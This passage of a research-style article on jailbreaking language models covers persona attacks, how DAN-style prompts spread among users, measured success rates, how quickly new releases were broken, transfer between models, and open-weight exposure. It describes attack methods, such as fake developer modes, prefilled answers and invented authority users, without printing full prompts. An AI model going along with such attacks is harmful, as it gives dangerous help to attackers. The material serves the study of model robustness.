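| Persona and rewording | 0.8% | 68.1% |

The persona alone nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's refusals but hardly changed the number of harmful answers, because the model gave evasive or harmless replies instead. Adding the persona to rewording raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. The persona also worked on models it had not been developed for. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the refusal rate only to 87.5% when used alone, but it raised the success rate of rewording from 49% to 81%.

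Zhang and colleagues then selected personas that produced more harmful answers, rather than fewer refusals. On a second set of requests, the best of these personas raised the rate of harmful answers from 22.5% to 45.1% when used alone, but gave no clear benefit when combined with other methods. A persona's effect therefore depends on what its author optimised it to do, and the danger can be much smaller than a fall in refusals suggests.

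Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each part of their role-play texts contributed to harmful compliance. Adding instructions to a scenario raised compliance by 53.7 points on average, and adding a scenario to instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding a persona to both raised it by 12.4. The personas came from professional settings such as military intelligence and academic threat analysis. Earlier tests of AIM and DAN left open whether a character matters without an exemption from the rules. These results suggest that it matters somewhat, but less than the scenario and instructions.

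A role can also make a model safer. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, found that role-play improved safety behaviour when the persona was benign. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) used roles such as mother and judge to reduce DeepSeek-V3's unsafe outputs on a jailbreak test from 81.4% to 3.6%, although role-playing critics also revised the answers.

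Models don't always take on a bad character's values. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that leading models played villains less convincingly than good characters and had most trouble with traits such as deceit and manipulation. In *RoleCDE* (2026), models facing a dilemma tended to choose what their training favoured over what their assigned role would have chosen. Safety training clearly still has some effect during role-play.

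### Distraction and reasoning

DAN prompts are long, but they do not seem to work simply by burying the request in other material. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, distracting the model with unrelated requests worked on Claude v1.3 and AIM did not, which suggests that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. Reversing the rules about refusal also removed their effect, even though the model had a similar amount to read.

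Zhang and colleagues kept their personas to roughly 10 to 100 words, and these still cut refusals sharply. A long prompt is therefore not needed to reduce refusals, though length could still help turn an evasive reply into a harmful one. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the models' activations still indicated that the request was harmful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these prompts work only by distracting the model. A more direct test would compare a DAN prompt with neutral text of the same length.

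Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can identify a jailbreak in those steps, as the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has done. But Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-Doing* for cases in which a model complied even though its reasoning included the safety risk, and *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) associates thinking with a higher risk of jailbreaks.

The activation studies can't show whether reasoning helps. Chowdhury and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3 with its thinking mode off, and many of the other models tested were small chat models from 2024 or earlier. If the studies' findings extend to reasoning models, better recognition of jailbreaks will help only if training also makes the models refuse the jailbreaks they recognize. *HARC* proposes trying this by tying the harmfulness and refusal signals together.

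## How the prompts spread among users

A DAN-style prompt is plain text, so anyone who sees a working one can copy it, change a few words and post it again. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced this copying across Reddit, Discord and several websites during ChatGPT's first year. The paper was published at a computer-security conference in 2024 and is still the main measurement of how jailbreaks pass from user to user, although the models it tested are now old and some of the forums have closed.

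### What the researchers collected

Shen and colleagues gathered prompts from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023.

| Place | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 servers | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

The researchers mostly let users decide what counted as a jailbreak. They looked for tags such as "Jailbreak" on Reddit, Discord and the website FlowGPT. They collected every prompt from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak and from Jailbreak Chat, the site that supplied Liu and colleagues' 78 prompts. Three people then labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly.

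Jailbreaks made up 9.3% of the collection, but that share doesn't show how common they were, because two of the three Reddit forums contributed only jailbreaks. The total of 1,405 jailbreaks is also the sum of the counts for the 14 sources, so a prompt that users posted in two places seems to be counted twice.

### Sorting the prompts into families

To track how people rewrote a prompt, the researchers had to identify which texts were versions of one another. They compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. About 4,500 of the 986,310 possible links (0.457%) passed this threshold.

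The researchers then ran a community-detection algorithm, which looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce. It found 131 such groups. The paper calls them communities, but "families" is clearer because they are groups of texts. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the count doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm. A different similarity threshold could have changed it more.

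About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small family came from two accounts, appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear. That can be only part of the explanation, because when the researchers tested a sample on GPT-3.5, prompts from the smaller families succeeded almost as often as those from the large ones (64% of attempts, compared with 69%).

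The family the paper labels "Basic" contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. It involved 39 accounts, and its last prompt dates from 11 October 2023. Another family, built around a fake developer mode, involved 40 accounts and lasted until 15 November.

Because the families are defined by wording, prompts that share an idea can fall into different ones. "DAN" is among the ten most distinctive terms in four of the 11 large families, and "BetterDAN" is among those of a fifth. DAN prompts outlasted the Basic family, with new prompts in one of the other DAN families still appearing in late November 2023.

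### DAN's first appearance

DAN probably appeared around 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Washington Post dates Walker's post to that month, and Know Your Meme dates the first guide to 15 December. In a screenshot of Walker's conversation that Kotaku reproduced, ChatGPT answers as DAN and gives the date as 14 December. The screenshot would be poor evidence by itself, because Walker had told the character to claim that it could tell the time, but it fits the other two accounts. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from more than three weeks later, on 8 January 2023, and comes from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTPromptGenius.

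The researchers probably missed Walker's post because they selected posts from r/ChatGPT, where he published it, by tag. They would have missed an early post without the right tag. Their jailbreaks from that forum begin only in February 2023, and they found fewer than ten from December 2022 in all their sources combined.

The Washington Post reports that Walker took inspiration from people on Reddit who were getting ChatGPT to behave like a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl". His post rose to the top of the forum, and others copied the prompt and shared the results. The prompt attracted little notice elsewhere because ChatGPT was not yet widely known. DAN 5.0 drew wider attention in February.

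### How fast the prompts travelled

In the collection, variants of DAN first appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord on 9 February 2023, about a month after the first sighting. DAN 5.0 had been released five days earlier, and the surge of interest in it may explain the timing. DAN may also have spread sooner, because seven of the 12 sources with known dates have no prompts of any kind from before February 2023, so any earlier copies there would be missing. Reddit users were already posting revised versions within days of the original.

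The order in which prompts reached different platforms is probably more reliable. Large families usually began on Reddit or Discord and tended to reach websites last. On average, a family reached a website 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

Prompt families that began on Discord took longer to spread to other platforms. One, built around an amoral character called Anarchy, took 109 days to reach a website and 142 to reach Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest that the delay was deliberate. Users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection, which can extend a prompt's useful life.

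The researchers could observe this only because they had access to the server. They found their six servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest for channels that collected prompts. They could not see prompts that stayed in smaller or more private groups. The true delays may therefore be longer for the prompts that users guard most carefully, and some of those may never have become public.

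### The people who shared them

Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that shared at least one jailbreak prompt, of which 632 (79%) did so only once. They conclude that most sharers were amateurs, and they note that commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked. People who posted prompts could therefore have them tested by strangers.

Twenty-eight accounts, 3.5% of the total, refined and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each and produced roughly 18% of the prompts. The most active, a Discord account, posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days and soon adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

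These figures are approximate, since one person can hold several accounts and the prompts from Jailbreak Chat had no account information. They also exclude people who used a prompt without posting about it, so the study can't show how many people used DAN.

Users' motives are harder to measure. Walker told Business Insider that ChatGPT's restrictions also blocked content that probably should have been allowed. In April 2023, Fortune quoted Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, who compared jailbreakers with people who hacked telephone systems in the 1950s. She saw mostly "playful hacker behavior" but thought others could use the same methods for worse purposes.

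### From forums to prompt websites

The website Jailbreak Chat kept the most popular prompts at the top, whereas forum posts soon drop out of view. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), anyone could submit a prompt, which went on the site after a brief check. Registered users then voted it up if it worked and down if it failed. They could change their votes later, so a prompt's score could fall once a developer had blocked it. On 9 June 2023 the top prompt was a developer-mode jailbreak. The site lasted into 2024, although Shen and colleagues found that it stopped adding prompts after May 2023.

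Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks in the collection. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues describe this as a migration to websites that collect prompts. In practice it was a move to one website, FlowGPT, because their data from the other two ended by June. Two of the six Discord servers also produced nothing after September, and a third had stopped in April. FlowGPT's share therefore grew partly because other sources disappeared.

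FlowGPT let users package a jailbreak with a model and release the two as a ready-made service, so visitors no longer had to copy the prompt into a chatbot. According to Shen and colleagues, Reddit and Discord were then used more for advertising. Two of the 11 large families appeared only on FlowGPT. The company's security team was investigating the concerns the researchers had reported to it when the researchers wrote their paper.

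FlowGPT also asked people who uploaded a prompt to name the model it was for. Nearly 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% for GPT-4. A few were for open-weight models, including Llama 2 and two others based on Llama. People were already writing jailbreaks for open-weight models in 2023, but the great majority of the prompts in circulation were written for ChatGPT.

### How well the prompts worked on six models

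Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, and checked the questions for relevance. They asked each model every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They also asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt.

The table shows the share of attempts that produced an answer, across all 13 subjects and on illegal activity alone.

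| Model | Weights | All subjects, asked plainly | All subjects, with a jailbreak | Illegal activity, asked plainly | Illegal activity, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 41.0% | 68.5% | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 44.2% | 68.5% | 1.3% | 54.4% |
| PaLM 2 | Closed | 52.8% | 55.5% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| ChatGLM | Open | 59.7% | 68.1% | 11.3% | 46.8% |
| Vicuna | Open | 47.7% | 65.6% | 6.7% | 52.6% |
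| Dolly | Open | 85.7% | 87.0% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

The figures for illegal activity are more informative because many of the other questions asked for legal or financial advice or for help with political campaigns, and most of the models usually answered these without a jailbreak. One jailbreak prompt, for sexual role-play, even made GPT-3.5 refuse a request for campaign emails that it had answered without the prompt.

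Most of the prompts were written for ChatGPT, but they worked about as well on two of the open-weight models, ChatGLM and Vicuna. Both refused most plain questions about illegal activity but answered about half of them when a jailbreak prompt was added, much like GPT-4. Vicuna had no preference training of its own. It seems to have learned some refusals from the 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT that its developers trained it on.

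Databricks trained Dolly on 15,000 examples written by its employees, with no preference training. Dolly answered more than three-quarters of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak prompt, and adding one made no difference. All three open-weight models had only 6 to 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

Users who chose their prompts well could also do better than the averages suggest. Fifteen of the 55 prompts succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on GPT-3.5, and the best ones succeeded at least 91% of the time on every model. Five exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, and tended to get longer over the year, but longer prompts had no clear advantage.

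Small differences between models mean little here because ChatGLM, one of the models under test, also served as the judge. Its labels matched human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400 answers. The researchers told ChatGLM to count only answers that addressed the question, not general descriptions of the topic.

Outside filters helped only a little on average. Shen and colleagues tried three with GPT-3.5. The best, OpenAI's own moderation service, lowered the average success rate by 9 percentage points, but lowered the rate for the most effective prompt by 43 points. The other two lowered the average by 3 points or less.

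### The fall in November 2023

The researchers repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version. It dropped to 10.3% on the 6 November version, where about 71% of the prompts succeeded in fewer than a tenth of attempts. The rate for the best prompts fell from 99.8% to 47.7%.

GPT-3.5 had not become stricter about the questions themselves, since the November version answered 41.6% of them without a jailbreak, almost exactly as many as the March version. But the model refused even harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, when the researchers combined them with the failed jailbreaks. They suspected that an undisclosed safeguard was reacting to the jailbreak text. This fits Feng and colleagues' observation that GPT-3.5 tended to refuse prompts in which the name DAN was prominent. Rewording the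 jailbreak prompts restored some of their effectiveness.

The success rate of prompts from the smaller families fell almost as far, from 64.4% to 16.2%. Three of the 129 prompts that the researchers sampled from these families still succeeded more than 80% of the time, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. This is consistent with less public prompts lasting longer, but three prompts are too few to show it.

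Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's patches ended the use of the Basic family, which includes the original DAN prompt. But the last prompt in that family appeared almost four weeks before OpenAI released the November version to developers. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT before that release, or users may have moved on to other prompts.

### Where prompts circulate now

By 2025, publicly posted jailbreaks worked much less well against leading closed models. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) monitored Reddit, Discord, X, GitHub and security forums from January to May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, of which 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from the security forums. They tried each prompt in 71 altered forms on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2% of the attempts produced clearly harmful content.

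That figure isn't directly comparable with Shen and colleagues' results. It averages over dozens of alterations, some of which may have broken a working prompt, and another 45% of the responses were ambiguous or partly compliant. The study also tested no open-weight models. The paper describes filters that reduce about 2.1 million posts a day to 2,800 unique prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 198 prompts it analysed from five months. The shares for each platform are therefore only a rough guide.

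In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the best-known public forum for these prompts. It had more than 229,000 members at the time, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), up from about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues collected their data. The notice on the page cited a rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit.

A report in The Star (2025) points to a more specific reason. It describes an investigation by the magazine WIRED into Reddit users who used Google's and OpenAI's tools to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini images. After WIRED alerted Reddit, the company removed one such request and the resulting image, and said it had banned the forum. A spokesperson cited Reddit's rule against intimate images made without consent. The report's timing and subject suggest that this was the same forum. If so, jailbreaks for image tools probably contributed more to the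 ban than text prompts like DAN.

From 15 January 2026, X's terms of service forbade jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at overriding safety controls, and users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub was removing repositories, but didn't name any.

Bans of this kind remove prompts but also move users to other platforms. PiunikaWeb described former Reddit users filling Discord servers and taking their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can moderate. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers a study by the threat-intelligence organisation Open Measures, which found jailbreakers mainly on 4chan, Discord and the messaging service Telegram. Shen and colleagues collected nothing from 4chan or Telegram, so repeating their study with the same sources would miss much of the current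 activity. Telegram groups also share methods for image tools. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* discusses a group that targets the chatbot built into X.

Some sellers now offer AI services that let customers avoid searching for a jailbreak prompt that still works. Markovic reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (September 2026) that the security company Sophos had found a subscription service called Luciferus on sale. The seller presented it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, and Sophos found that it could generate malware.

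## How soon known prompts work on a new release

In the title of SPLX's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025), "in Minutes" refers to how long the security company's attack took. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, had released the model days earlier.

Stories about fast jailbreaks often conflate three lengths of time. The time between a model's release and the first public claim of a jailbreak depends mostly on how many people are trying. The time until the first measured success rate is published also includes running the experiment and writing it up. The time a tester spends working to jailbreak the model is more informative about the model, but it varies with the tester's skill and is much shorter if somebody has already written a suitable prompt.

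If an existing prompt for an older model works unchanged on a new release, the new model was probably vulnerable from its first day, even if nobody reported this for weeks.

### Claims in the first days

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Laptop Mag's *DeepSeek jailbreakers are tricking the chatbot into bad-mouthing the Chinese government* cites a post from the same day by a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny. Daily Dot reported that by 27 January people on X were sharing screenshots in which R1 called Taiwan a country.

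Many of these early posts were about political censorship. R1's restrictions on discussing Taiwan are different from its restrictions on helping with crimes, and a prompt that overcomes one may fail against the other. A claim that someone has "jailbroken" a Chinese model therefore means little without details of what the model said.

The Laptop Mag reporter tried a trick that was going around and couldn't get it to work. DeepSeek may have blocked it by then, or it may have failed by chance. A model's output is partly random, so a prompt can fail and then succeed a minute later. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten, a person who tries it ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success. People rarely post the refusals. A screenshot shows at most that a model gave a certain answer once, and a reader usually can't tell how many attempts came before it or whether the answer was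 correct.

When a model is released in stages, it matters which release a jailbreak claim refers to. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users of its own service on 16 July 2026, and someone publicly claimed a jailbreak on 17 July. Moonshot did not release the weights until 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so the claim could only be about the hosted model. Even if the jailbreak was genuine, it is not evidence that releasing the weights made K3 easier to attack. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run, so most people who try a prompt on K3 will still do so through Moonshot or another host.

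Claims of jailbreaks appear just as quickly for closed models. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release in August 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson had said the model underwent about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. One of the groups said it needed only three messages to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail. The speed of the first claim is evidently a poor way to distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, or heavily tested models from neglected ones.

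### The first measurements

The first published measurement of R1 came on 31 January 2025, 11 days after its release. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts and that all 50 succeeded. Without a success rate for direct requests, it is unclear how much the jailbreaks contributed.

The first jailbreak results for gpt-oss appeared in OpenAI's model card on the day of release, 5 August 2025. The card also contains indirect evidence about other developers' models, because OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past refusals by DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 when comparing them with gpt-oss on questions about biological weapons. Kimi K2 came out while this work was under way, so OpenAI was using jailbreaks on it within about a month of its release. OpenAI did not report how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

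DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. Three days later, *Limitations & Safety* (2026), an anonymous web page about the model, noted that no independent red-teaming results had appeared. FAR.AI published its test on 11 May.

On 23 July, before Kimi K3's weights were released, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on attacking software and a simulated company network, not on resisting jailbreaks. K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks, so a user would not have needed a jailbreak for them. Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), which did test jailbreaks, followed on 10 August.

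Moonshot then launched an upgraded model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its service on 23 October (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). FAR.AI tested it too, and Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that it answered 0.3% of harmful requests when asked plainly. When they started its answer for it with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%.

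| Model | Release | Earliest dated claim | Earliest dated jailbreak measurement | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 (11 days) | Laptop Mag; Fortune |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | – | 17 July 2025 (days) | Willison; SPLX |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | – | 5 August 2025 (same day, by the developer) | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | – | 11 May 2026 (17 days) | *Limitations & Safety*; *Security Stress Test* |
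| Kimi K3, service | 16 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 10 August 2026 (25 days) | UK AISI and CAISI; Agarwal |
| Kimi K3, weights | 27 July 2026 | Before release | 10 August 2026 (14 days) | Willison; Agarwal |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, service | 23 October 2026 | – | 9 November 2026 (17 days) | Constantin; Struppek and colleagues |

A dash means that no reliable date is available, though someone may have made a claim. Earlier claims and tests may exist for any of these models, so the intervals are upper limits. One-day gaps are also imprecise because developers and reporters work in different time zones. For example, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) dates Moonshot's announcement to 24 October, the day after Constantin's article appeared.

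The intervals measure the time from release to publication, not how long each model resisted jailbreaks. FAR.AI published 17 days after V4-Pro's release, but one of the prompts it used was older than the model and could have been tried on the day of release.

### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI asked V4-Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism. According to *Security Stress Test*, the model answered none of these requests when they were made without a jailbreak prompt. FAR.AI then added, unchanged, a jailbreak prompt written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media, and V4-Pro answered every request.

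The direct-request rate was therefore 0% and the ASR 100%, so the prompt accounts for the whole difference. The prompt simulates a developer test mode with no restrictions. It is not strictly DAN-style, but it shares the relevant features: it is written in advance, states that the rules are suspended, and works for one request after another.

FAR.AI estimated that the attack using the public prompt took about 15 minutes of effort, not counting the time someone had already spent writing the prompt for V3.2. A reusable jailbreak is useful in practice because it saves that time. Two other attacks took about 45 minutes and two and a half hours to develop, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. One invented a user with special authority, and the other made it look as though the model had already judged the request safe. Both needed control over more than the user's message, while the public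 prompt, the easiest of the three attacks, needed only that message.

By contrast, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested the smaller gpt-oss model for about 15 hours and judged it exceptionally robust to prompt-only jailbreaks, although they eventually broke it. The two teams used different attacks and requests, so the gap between 15 minutes and 15 hours is only a rough sign that developers' choices affect how hard an attacker has to work.

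FAR.AI also found that V4-Pro kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. Its short write-up omits the number of requests and who or what judged the answers, so the exact percentages are hard to assess. The perfect refusal rate also depends on which requests are used. The hosting company Ubicloud scored V4-Pro 84 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests from published tests, compared with about 98 for Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

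FAR.AI ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official API, so none of them required the weights. This evidence points to a failure by DeepSeek, which controlled the service and could have screened incoming messages for a text that was already public. *Security Stress Test* nevertheless presents the easy reuse of a fixed prompt as a risk inherent to open-weight releases. Open weights did not create the problem, but they make it last longer because DeepSeek cannot patch the copies people have downloaded.

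### Similar models, similar weaknesses

Jailbreak prompts may transfer between models because developers train them on similar text with similar methods, which leaves them with similar weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a version of this idea on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

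The researchers combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). A prompt's strength on a model was its average score over the ten answers. The prompt counted as a success if at least one of those answers scored 0.5 or higher.

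The researchers measured the similarity between models with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations lay closest to it in a given model. Two models' similarity is the number of these neighbour links that they share, divided by the number found in either:

similarity = shared links ÷ all links

A score of 0 means that the models have no neighbours in common, and 1 means that they group the prompts identically. Angell and colleagues then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. It always predicted success well in highly similar pairs. Results varied in less similar pairs, but some of these also showed strong transfer, so models can evidently share weaknesses without scoring as similar.

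This result concerns how prompts rank, so it doesn't show that most jailbreaks carry over between similar models. If the same prompts work best on two models, a prompt's strength on one will predict its success on the other, even if nearly all the prompts fail on the second.

The researchers also changed the similarity directly, which is better evidence of cause. They trained one model (the student) to imitate another's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless, and mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. They did this with three pairs of models, each pair drawn from two different families. Similarity rose in all three, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and prompts that worked well on the student became more likely to work on the model it had imitated.

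A model trained on another model's output can pick up its weaknesses along with its ordinary behavior. That could help explain why jailbreak prompts written for ChatGPT worked in 2023 on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. But the prompts worked nearly as well on ChatGLM, so this kind of training can't be the only explanation.

*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a warning from the security coordination centre CERT/CC, lists ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek among the services whose safeguards a single type of attack could bypass. The attack asks the model to imagine itself as a character in a scenario. Different companies built these models, so the weakness probably comes from something they have in common, such as training that rewards a model for going along with a fictional set-up. Because one type of attack can include many differently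 worded prompts, the warning is weaker evidence that an exact text will transfer from one model to another.

### Successors and predecessors

A new version of a model may also have the old one's weaknesses, because developers often reuse training data, safety examples or even the weights. Angell and colleagues found that training a small Llama model to imitate a larger related model barely changed how similar the two were. They suggest that such models are already about as similar as they can get, because they share training data or because the developer trained one on the other's output.

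The prompt may have worked on V4-Pro because the model inherited a weakness from V3.2, which is the obvious explanation, or because it would have worked on many models that nobody had trained against it. FAR.AI's test can't show which explanation is right. Trying the same text on several other developers' models would help distinguish the two. If it failed on most of them, inheritance would be the better explanation.

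Comparing Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro would be a cleaner experiment. Maier concludes from Moonshot's description that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included substantially more reinforcement learning. Anyone could run the same prompts on both models and see which ones the extra training blocked. The FAR.AI result shows that K3.1 Pro's safeguards were still easy to bypass after that training, but not that a prompt written for K3 still worked on it.

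Known prompts can also stop working on a new version. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, for example, resisted most of the prompts that had worked on the version before it. A prompt keeps working on the next version only if the developer doesn't stop it through training or a filter, and V4-Pro's developer evidently had not. OpenAI did make fixes to GPT-5 after testing the model with FAR.AI, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* credits those fixes with helping to improve the model's safety.

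### When old wording fails

A prompt that one company has blocked may still work on another's model. The threat-intelligence company KELA reported in January 2025 that the "Evil Jailbreak", a persona without ethical limits first used on ChatGPT two years earlier, worked on R1. SecurityWeek described the persona as an evil confidant and reported that an unrestricted one called Leo also worked. Both had stopped working on ChatGPT. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 test, GPT-4 had already resisted a similar character in user messages. The wording may have differed, but R1 was vulnerable to an approach that OpenAI had dealt with long before.

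KELA and SecurityWeek described demonstrations, so their reports don't show how often the personas worked. Both also reported successes, and a company that tries twenty old prompts and finds two that work is more likely to write about those two than about the eighteen that failed.

Results are more mixed in tests that report every outcome. In July 2026 Ubicloud tested models against two kinds of published attack, machine-optimised strings and prompts written by an AI model. Kimi K2.6 scored 100 out of 100 for resisting them, the same as the closed Claude Opus 4.8, and V4-Pro scored 93.5. Ubicloud sells hosting, so it has a commercial interest in how these models compare, but the scores fit the general pattern of well-known attack texts becoming less effective.

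V4-Pro resisted most of the attacks in a standard collection, but two months earlier it had answered every one of FAR.AI's requests when given a single prompt from social media. These results are compatible because an attacker who tries an old jailbreak at random will probably fail on a current model, but has a much better chance with a prompt known to have worked on the previous version. A developer can test that same prompt before release.

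## Why released weights stay exposed

DeepSeek could have blocked the recycled prompt that worked on V4-Pro, but only on its own service. It had no control over the copies that people had already downloaded. The argument that open-weight models stay exposed after release starts from this difference. It makes four claims about people who run a private copy:

- They can leave out the outside filters.
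- The developer cannot patch their copy or take it back.
- They control everything the model reads, and can keep trying with nobody watching.
- They can alter the weights to undo the safety training.

Each of these would weaken a model's protection on its own, so an objection to one doesn't answer the others. How much the exposure matters depends on what the model can do and how well closed models resist attack.

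### Running a model without its filters

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, so people who download the model get no screening or monitoring unless they set it up themselves.

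Customers of a closed model can't choose whether to run its safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. It can also shut down accounts, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out, whereas nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model.

Few people can run the most capable open-weight models themselves. Vonk (2026) notes in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware. Most people will therefore use the model through a host, which can install filters. Filters help against casual misuse but do little against a determined user, who can rent the hardware or look for a host that doesn't filter. Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary computers, so their users don't need a host.

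Leaving out a filter also matters only if the filter was effective. The filters that Shen and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 in 2023 helped only a little on average. Some closed models now resist jailbreaks much better than GPT-3.5 did, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from filters and how much from training.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

When OpenAI changed GPT-3.5 in November 2023, most known jailbreak prompts stopped working on it. If GPT-3.5 had been downloadable, anyone could have kept the older version. A private copy has only the safety training it had on the day of release, while its user can try every technique discovered since. Developers can also withdraw a closed model and bring it back later, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

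The developer's last chance to act is therefore before release. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own service first and held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety evaluation and hardening. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

One answer to the worry about permanent copies is that they matter less as better models appear. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

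Defenders can use that time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared.

This answer works better for hacking than for weapons. An old model's ability to exploit a software flaw is worth much less once people have installed the fix, but instructions for making a poison are as dangerous five years after the model's release as they were on the first day.

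### Control over the whole conversation

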